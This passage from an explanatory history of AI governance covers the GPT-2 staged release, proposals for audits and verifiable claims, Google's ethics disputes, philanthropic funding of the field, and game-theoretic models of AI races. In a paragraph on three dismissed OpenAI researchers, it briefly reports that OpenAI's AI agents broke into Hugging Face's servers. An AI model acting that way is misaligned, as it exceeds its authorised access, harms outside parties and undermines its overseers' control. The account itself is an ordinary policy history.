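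These competing companies could discuss shared problems at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. Universities and campaign groups joined later. The Partnership couldn't force the companies to do anything. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change how its corporate members behaved.

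### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. When prompted on a familiar subject, such as Brexit, the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that the company would release only a much smaller version because people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse.

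The malicious use report had made a similar argument, and Clark, Brundage and Dario Amodei had worked on both the report and the announcement. Dafoe, Ding, Tse and Calo had commented on drafts of the announcement, which quoted the Charter's prediction that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

OpenAI knew that other groups could build a similar model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. In May it turned the decision into a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and look for misuse in between, while selected partners studied the unreleased versions. Synced (2019) reported the last release on 5 November.

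| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text written by different versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. The full model scored only slightly higher than the version released in August 2019, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

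The partners found that GPT-2 could be misused. In another Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

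Detecting machine-written text was also difficult. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged this too inaccurate to use alone. If a detector were right 95% of the time about both human and machine writing, and 10,000 of a million posts came from machines, it would catch 9,500 of those but also wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people.

After nine months, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" of GPT-2. It had found some online discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. It conceded that it could not know about every threat.

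### Did withholding GPT-2 achieve anything?

Some researchers called the decision a publicity stunt. Others made more specific objections, several of which MIT Technology Review reported in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had built his own copy of GPT-2, argued that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it prevented replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned the publicity around it.

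The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth. Clark defended the decision by arguing that anyone who eventually builds AGI will need past examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that the field had to create some.

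Huyen was probably right about GPT-2 itself. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. The lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay worked, because the model may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. Clark's argument that the delay was a rehearsal is harder to dismiss, since a rehearsal is most useful when the danger is small.

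Other developers copied OpenAI's practice of withholding larger models. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, their fake news generator. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a small version of its model, and the software company Hugging Face decided not to release the large version of a chatbot based on GPT-2. The Partnership on AI held a dinner on the subject with OpenAI and then began a project on publication norms, which led to recommendations in 2021.

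Nobody was obliged to follow any of this. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a website before publishing the model itself. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the model 12 days later. In 2020, instead of repeating its own earlier experiment, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its servers and sold access to it, an approach that researchers later called structured access. This gave OpenAI more control over misuse, but it also gave the company a product to sell, so outsiders could no longer tell how much of its secrecy was for safety.

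### Making a company's claims checkable

By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published principles for AI, but outsiders had few ways of checking whether the organisations followed them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) tried to solve this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The paper's 59 authors came from companies, universities and think tanks, including OpenAI, Google, FHI and CSET. They pointed out that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, technology and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of its advertising.

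They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that people can test with evidence. "We take safety seriously" would not qualify, but "an outside team tried for a month to make this model reveal private data, and failed" would. The report made ten recommendations, and three of its ideas show how the checking might work:

- **Third-party audits.** An independent auditor gets secure access to information that the company has good reason to keep private, such as its code or training data, and reports whether the company's claims are accurate. Somebody has to pay for this, and the auditor needs a reputation to lose.
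- **Incident sharing.** A company that reports an accident bears all the embarrassment, while its competitors get most of the benefit. A trusted third party could therefore collect reports confidentially and remove the company's name before sharing them.
- **Detailed accounts of computing power.** If a company has far more computing power than it reports using on the project under audit, the auditor can ask what else it is running.

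The proposals were cautious. On audits, Brundage and colleagues asked only for a task force to study how to organise and fund them. But the report moved the discussion from what companies should promise to how anyone could check those promises, and outside testing of models later became one of the field's main policy ideas. Elizabeth Barnes, a co-author from OpenAI, later founded METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.

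The report also observed that employees are well placed to notice unsafe practices, if they feel able to speak up and managers take them seriously. Google had trouble with both outside advice and internal criticism.

### Google's advisory council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council to advise it on difficult issues such as facial recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed eight members, including the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council was to meet four times that year and publish a summary.

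One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, soon said he had declined the invitation. Google employees then published a letter demanding James's removal over views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Nearly 2,500 employees signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Google had wanted a range of perspectives, but critics thought some views disqualified a person from advising on fairness. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it couldn't function as intended "in the current environment".

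The council never met, so its failure doesn't show that Google ignored unwelcome advice. But Google chose the members, set their agenda and could end the council with a blog post. A council with independent appointments and a fixed term might have survived the dispute.

### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on errors in facial recognition, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she, the linguist Emily Bender and four others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the kind of language model that helped power Google's search engine. They warned about the models' energy use, training data too large for anyone to check for racism and other abuse, neglect of other kinds of research, and fluent text that misleads readers.

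In Gebru's account, the paper had passed internal review and gone to a conference when Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that her manager could read her the objections but not send them. Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she would leave after giving her team time to adjust. She also emailed a list for women colleagues, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing that email, and Gebru said Google had fired her.

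Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave a different account in an email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed in full. He said the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also said they had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru had set conditions for staying, Google had declined them, and the company respected "her decision to resign".

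Dean may have been right about the timing, but his complaint about missing research is weaker. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) counted 128 references in the draft and found that it did mention some efforts to reduce costs and measure bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Saying that Gebru resigned is also generous to Google, since she had proposed to leave later and Google chose the date.

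MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a protest. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying she had copied confidential documents. Simonite's sources said Mitchell had been searching her email for evidence of discrimination.

### Was access worth the dependence?

Policy researchers inside a company could study its models early and influence their release. OpenAI's policy staff could arrange tests of the full GPT-2 months before the public could use it, and their findings affected the company's decision about releasing it. An academic who found the same problems after the release in November 2019 could only have made recommendations for future releases.

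AI companies could decide which questions their policy researchers studied, who else got access to their models, and what the researchers published. Simonite notes that independent experts are sceptical of toxicity research funded by chemical companies, whereas company researchers were central to the study of AI's harms. Outside partners weren't fully independent either. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that testers might fear losing early access if they published unflattering results, and proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose the testers.

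In-house research is most convincing when the company has published data that others can check or when the findings are bad for its business, and least convincing when its staff conclude that its product is safe enough to sell.

### What became of the teams?

Clark remained at Anthropic and Dafoe at Google DeepMind. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, partly because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI dissolved his team, which had been advising on readiness for AGI. He then started a nonprofit to promote independent audits of AI companies.

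In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

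The researchers disputed this in an open letter. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

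OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, audits like those Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020 will work badly if employees have to guess which answers could get them fired. Before an audit begins, the company and the auditors need to agree on what staff may disclose.

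## Who paid for the field, and how fast did it grow?

AI companies paid for their own policy teams. Outside the companies, most research on governing advanced AI depended on a few people who had made fortunes in technology, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and, for nine months in 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Several large foundations also paid for work on AI and society, but mostly at other research centres. Governments began to spend large sums only in 2023.

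### The first grants

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which invited research proposals and received nearly 300. That July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Most were technical, but one studied how to keep weapons under human control and another studied the economic effects of AI. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy, two years before Dafoe started his programme at FHI.

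Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to the same round, its first grant in this area. It had begun as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017.

Other foundations were more interested in AI's effects on society. The Leverhulme Trust promised £10 million over ten years for the Cambridge centre named after it. In January 2017 the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation provided most of the $27 million for a new Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. Its main recipients were the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studied topics such as the use of algorithms in courts. The Hewlett Foundation gave the fund $1 million. Hewlett had paid for research on cybersecurity policy since 2014,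 which probably explains why it later supported CSET. In 2022 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife, Wendy, promised academics $125 million over five years through a new programme called AI2050.

The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund was about 90 times the size of what Open Philanthropy gave Yale for Dafoe's first group. In 2017, researchers studying biased algorithms could therefore apply to richer funders than those studying extreme risks. The CSET grant reversed this imbalance in 2019, though CSET spent most of the money on other security questions.

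### What did Open Philanthropy choose?

Of the 37 grants on Open Philanthropy's list for 2015 to 2020, 22 were almost entirely for AI governance. Sorted by recipient, they were:

| Recipient | Grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Security and foreign policy think tanks | 10 | CSET, CNAS, RAND, the Wilson Center |
| Other university researchers | 4 | Stanford's CISAC, the economist Robin Hanson |
| Dafoe's group at Yale and Oxford | 3 | |
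| Consultancies run by former senior officials | 2 | WestExec |
| Others | 3 | scholarships, the World Economic Forum |

Nearly half of these grants therefore went to think tanks that already advised governments or, like CSET, planned to do so. Open Philanthropy described four purposes for its grants. The first was research on how AI might develop and which nearer-term aims would help, for which it funded GovAI. The second was advocacy for the few aims it felt sure of, such as better ways to establish that an advanced system is safe. The third was field-building, including scholarships and career advice, and the fourth was training and advice for governments and companies.

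Grant counts don't show the large differences in grant size, and the funding totals depend on guesses. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and estimated that between 35% and 90% of it, or $10.5 million to $27 million, supported governance. Including or excluding this grant changes any total for the field's early years more than including or excluding all of Dafoe's funding.

### How a risk of harm changes a grant's value

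Open Philanthropy's hits-based giving allowed for many failures, but a harder problem in AI governance was that the funder often didn't know whether achieving an aim would make the world better or worse. It called this sign uncertainty. Faster AI development, for example, might bring economic growth that makes countries more willing to cooperate, or it might leave too little time to make AI safe.

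Open Philanthropy illustrated the problem with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected benefit is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units

or one unit for every $25,000. The other grant also has a 40% chance of producing 100 units, but it has a 20% chance of doing equally great harm and a 40% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected benefit is

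0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units

or one unit for every $50,000. This grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, and yet it is worth only half as much as the safer one.

Ordinary failure matters much less than harm. A grant with a 1% chance of producing 4,000 units also has an expected benefit of 40, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. But if the grant in the example has a chance q of causing the 100-unit harm, its expected benefit falls to 40 − 100q, which reaches zero when q is 40%. A funder that required one unit of expected benefit for every $30,000 would have to reject the grant once q passed about 7%.

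The arithmetic is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as Open Philanthropy pointed out, but nobody knew q for a licensing law or a treaty. If q could be anything from zero to 40%, the same grant might be excellent or worthless, so the example shows why a funder would be cautious but not how cautious it should be.

Funding people and institutions was still risky, since a researcher trained at a funder's expense might go on to speed up dangerous work or campaign for a bad law. But people can change their plans as they learn more, which is easier than reversing a law, and the same expertise could be useful for several different policies.

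### People before policies

Money was not the main constraint at first. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in the area. He described three obstacles:

- There were only a few thousand longtermists in the world, by his estimate, compared with about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States, and very few of them had the right skills.
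- Open Philanthropy could have paid other people to pursue useful aims, but it didn't know which aims were useful.
- Research that might settle this was hard to hand over to people who didn't think about the problem in longtermist terms.

As a result, most of the money went to people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, did not sympathize with longtermism and might never have heard of it. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible aims with experienced colleagues, and thought they might agree on these even less than they had a few years earlier.

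He therefore advised longtermists to build skills and a good reputation over many years, so that they would be in useful positions during an "AI crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions. If such a period came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected national security officials, the largest technology companies and perhaps a few chipmakers to make many of the decisions. Open Philanthropy followed similar reasoning in its grants. For example, it gave GovAI $2,537,600 over two years for research and for a "talent pipeline" of people who wanted to enter the field, and it also paid for fellowships in government.

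This advice made sense if the important decisions were decades away. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* noted that slowly growing a large field of experts looks less promising if transformative AI is coming soon. Someone who started a doctorate on Muehlhauser's advice in 2021 might have finished it in 2026, after the earliest date in his range.

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen defended the funder's early strategy, writing that it had deliberately supported people who disagreed about both the risks and the remedies. For example, two groups it had funded published papers with conflicting findings on whether language models help people make biological weapons. By 2025 the funder was also more willing to favour particular policies. Berger and Oehlsen listed California's SB 53, a bill requiring safety practices of large AI developers, among the kinds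 of work they valued, though they remained sceptical of most regulation that wouldn't reduce the worst risks.

### Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and a gift of cryptocurrency

Tallinn's money reached the field mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making grants in 2019. Several advisers separately rate each application at different levels of funding, and a program combines their ratings in a way that favours projects one adviser strongly supports over projects that everyone mildly likes. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023 and ranks it second to Open Philanthropy. GovAI was among the fund's recipients.

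The field depended more on Moskovitz and Tuna than the number of funders might suggest. The Long-Term Future Fund gave small grants, typically about $25,000, to people who wanted to change careers or do independent research. About 40% of the fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

Bankman-Fried seemed likely to change this. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety by August, according to the *Overview*. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in the whole of 2023, so the Future Fund had become a funder of similar size within six months. One of its smaller grants, of $250,000, was for a new version of the expert survey Dafoe had helped run in 2016.

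In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which did not have enough to repay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Recipients also faced demands to return money they had already received, because American bankruptcy law allows the recovery of some payments made shortly before a company fails. The *Overview* leaves grants made after 11 August out of its total because recipients had to return many of them. A court convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

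The direct loss to AI governance was probably moderate, because the largest AI grants in the *Overview*'s sample were for technical work. But organisations had planned around a second very large donor, and after November they had to compete for money from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn with everyone else who had lost a grant.

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. That was roughly twice what Open Philanthropy had ever given to AI safety, by the *Overview*'s count. The gift made the institute rich enough to campaign without asking other funders for approval. The *Overview* leaves the gift off its chart of annual spending. Including it would make Open Philanthropy look much less dominant.

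### Government money

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. The sum was more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year, though it was a budget rather than money already spent. The US National Science Foundation promised $20 million over two years for research on safe AI systems, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. Canada, Australia and the European Union later funded their own offices.

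Most of this money supported technical research or official testing of AI models, so it did little for political scientists who wanted to study treaties. But government institutes could hire people philanthropists had trained. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that private donors could build expertise before governments were ready to regulate. He also thought the government institutes had struggled to keep staff.

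### How many people work on AI governance?

The guess of 60 people in January 2022 covered only those motivated by concern for the very long term. Later that year, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* counted full-time researchers at each organisation. It estimated that 86 people did non-technical work, with a range from 41 to 203, and rounded this to 100. The estimate included 10 people at CSET, about a fifth of its staff. One reader thought 55 was nearer the truth, partly because few CSET researchers worked on AI safety.

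A follow-up by the same author, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), put the number at about 500. The increase looks fivefold, but the later list is much broader. Its entries add up as follows:

| Where people worked | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve organisations on both lists | 76 | 166 |
| Organisations founded before 2022 but missing from the earlier list | not counted | 107 |
| New government offices in Britain, the EU and the United States | none | 85 |
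| Everyone else | 10 | 131 |
| Total | 86 | 489 |

More than a fifth of the people in the 2025 total worked at organisations that existed at the time of the first count but were left out of it. These organisations include AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies the effects of data and AI on society. "Everyone else" includes campaigners as well as researchers, with 20 people at Pause AI. The number of people at the twelve organisations on both lists slightly more than doubled in three years, growing by about 30% a year. This is the best estimate of the original field's growth, though it leaves out new organisations. It is rough because the author guessed each figure from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications.

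Another measure is the number of researchers who tag their Google Scholar profiles "AI governance", which rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. Scholars choose their own tags, so the total includes people who study company compliance or data protection and have no particular interest in extreme risks. The increase is better evidence that the phrase became popular than that the strand of research Dafoe started grew sevenfold.

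Total individual grants for AI governance show the largest growth of any measure, rising 46-fold from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The totals were $1.5 million in 2020, $3.6 million in 2021 and $10.3 million in 2022. The series skips 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million, and the 2021 figure can't include the $46.9 million in new support that CSET received that year. With those grants included, 2019 and 2021 would both be far above 2023, and funding would no longer rise steadily. The series is still useful as a rough guide to funding growth outside CSET.

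### Coefficient Giving and the new fortunes

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it had worked mainly with one philanthropic partner, Good Ventures, and now advised several major donors. The organization had directed more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014.

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI then rose quickly, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These sums cover technical safety, security and field-building, so they can't be compared with the governance figures above. The largest grant, $160 million, was for a new technical research organisation called Resolution. The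 research group Epoch AI, whose data on AI progress many governance researchers use, received $68 million over three years.

The shortage of good grants that Muehlhauser described in 2021 had eased, and Coefficient Giving now saw staff time as its main constraint. It had decided that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and that money given to an organisation now was worth more than money given in two years. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after first discussing it. Moving this fast makes sense if transformative AI is close, but it leaves less time to ask whether a project might do harm.

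Other donors were growing too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on their giving, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year. The pledge covered all the foundation's causes, not just AI safety.

Much larger sums may follow if Anthropic and OpenAI shareholders sell their shares and donate the money. Smith cites an estimate that stock market listings by the two companies would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, nearly $40 billion would be shared across all causes. Berger said Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how much of it they would receive. Any of the money that went to AI governance would make the field more dependent on the success of companies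 it studies.

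## What did researchers find out about AI races?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who all had ties to FHI, built a mathematical model of AI races before the field had a name or much money. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), they asked how much safety competing teams would give up to build powerful AI first. Dafoe cited their paper in his 2018 agenda and defined a technology race as one in which being ahead brings large gains. In such a race, competitors have strong reasons to sacrifice other things they value, including safety and democracy.

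### The 2013 model

In the model, each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions always slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

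Suppose there are two teams, and both know how far the leader is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues state the result for this case without the intermediate steps, but they are short:

1. The leader chooses a safety level s. To win, the laggard has to choose a level just below s − lead.
2. If the laggard wins this way, its AI succeeds with a probability of almost s − lead, so winning is worth about that much.
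3. If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the laggard then gets 1 − e. Losing is therefore worth s(1 − e).
4. The laggard prefers to win only if s − lead > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead/e.

The leader therefore sets s = lead/e, or s = 1 if lead/e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
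|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose a safer level of 0.8, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way is worth more to the laggard than losing, which is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. So the leader has to stay at 0.5, where it can expect 0.5 and the laggard 0.2. If the laggard could make a binding promise not to compete, the leader could choose complete safety, and they would get 1 and 0.4. Both teams would be twice as well off, but in the model they can't make such a promise.

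### Why can knowing more be dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is set at random between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. They compared teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own. They thought the last case was close to the situation in 2013, when AI groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

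With enmity at 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would make the difference, so it has less reason to take the risk than a team that knows it is weak. But the strongest team wins, so when teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak, which is fairly rare. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger comes from a close contest between the top two, which is more common.

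Knowing other teams' capabilities can sometimes reduce the risk. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 78% if each knows only its own. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can reduce it when skill matters a lot and capabilities are private, because at least one team is then likely to be strong enough to be careful.

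Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They thought secrecy might help in some situations, although it would make trust harder to build. Their model is useful for identifying what makes a race more dangerous, but not for estimating how dangerous any actual race is, because nobody can measure a real company's lead on the model's scale.

### Is a close race always worse?

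In the 2013 model with public information, a smaller lead never makes the race less dangerous. Dafoe asked in 2018 whether this conclusion was robust, and in 2022 he helped show that it wasn't.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), studied states that can use a new technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one that is behind is too weak to have much chance, that state waits unless it catches up. But if it is very hostile and fairly capable, it may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the state can compete without being so reckless.

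Researchers also found that safety research can partly or wholly defeat its own purpose, an effect called risk compensation. For example, two states might consider a weapon with a 30% chance of causing a disaster too dangerous to use. If engineers reduce the chance to 10% and one state then decides to use the weapon, the risk rises from zero to 10%. Safety research still reduces the risk if states were going to use the technology anyway.

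*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revised the 2013 result on information by adding luck. The highest score always wins in the original model, but in the revised one a small advantage may only slightly improve a state's chances, so states gain less from cutting corners. Public information was more dangerous than private information only when small advantages were very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, it was safer on balance for rivals to know each other's capabilities, because many would discover that they were too far apart for racing to be worthwhile.

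Recent work by economists makes a stronger case for openness. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop. If the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop provided the other does too. Both stop in time to limit the danger if each can see immediately when the other has stopped, but if they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. A firm also has little reason to stop first if it thinks its rival will never stop.

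In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that can slow down and speed up again. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and they can hold each other to a safe pace without government help. Restraint is harder to maintain if a firm can hide its most advanced AI for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

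This hopeful result depends on firms knowing how large the danger is. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, present a gloomier model in which firms race to build AGI once the market is large enough, even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competing firms may also hold back for too long, hoping to learn from their rivals' experiments.

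### An experiment with 338 people

All these results depend on assumptions about how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a race game. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

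Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful. But whether the maximum was 60% or 90% made no significant difference, and people's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so.

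The effect in the paper's title is much less certain. Players who were behind seemed to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 versus 0.113). The game also left out the central problem of the 2013 model, because unsafe players endangered only themselves. The study is decent evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, but it didn't test whether they would endanger everyone else to win.

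### Can talk of a race cause one?

False beliefs about rivals can be dangerous if people copy what they think their rivals are doing. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who each led a research centre at Cambridge, made this concern prominent in the field. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they distinguished the danger of an actual race from the danger of describing AI development as one. They accepted that talk of a race partly reflected real events, such as companies competing for a few talented researchers and China announcing its ambitions. But they argued that even if there was no race, talking about one could create a climate of fear, discourage open discussion of safety and persuade others to start racing.

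The missile race of the 1950s is a good example, although Emery-Xu and colleagues use it to make a point about secrecy. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles. The United States had already built 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

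*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) similarly argued that there was no military AI arms race, but that believing in one could still lead armed forces to skimp on testing.

Some companies have good commercial reasons to encourage the belief that the US is in an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms promoted this idea in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk" of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation. The companies could still be right, and China's government did say it wanted to lead, but officials should be especially careful about accepting the argument from companies that would benefit from weaker rules.

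Winning a race might not make the winner safe. In the 2013 model, a team that builds a safe AI faces no further danger, but Danzig warned in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that superiority isn't the same as security. Danzig drew on experience with nuclear weapons, aircraft and computer networks, and expected sabotage as well as accidents.

### Sharing the prize and learning to cooperate

In the 2013 model, anything that makes losing less painful reduces the danger. This is one argument for the windfall clause, a company's promise to share extraordinary profits, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at GovAI set out in a 2020 report. The clause would apply only to profits above a very high level, for example 1% of world output, so making the promise in advance would cost a company little.

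The effect on a race could be large. Suppose enmity is 0.6, so a safe win is worth 1 to a team and a rival's safe win is worth 0.4. If the winner had to give the loser 0.2, the winner would get 0.8 and the loser 0.6. Losing would then be worth three quarters as much as winning, so enmity would fall to 0.25. A team with a lead of 0.3 could be completely safe, whereas before it faced a 50% chance of disaster.

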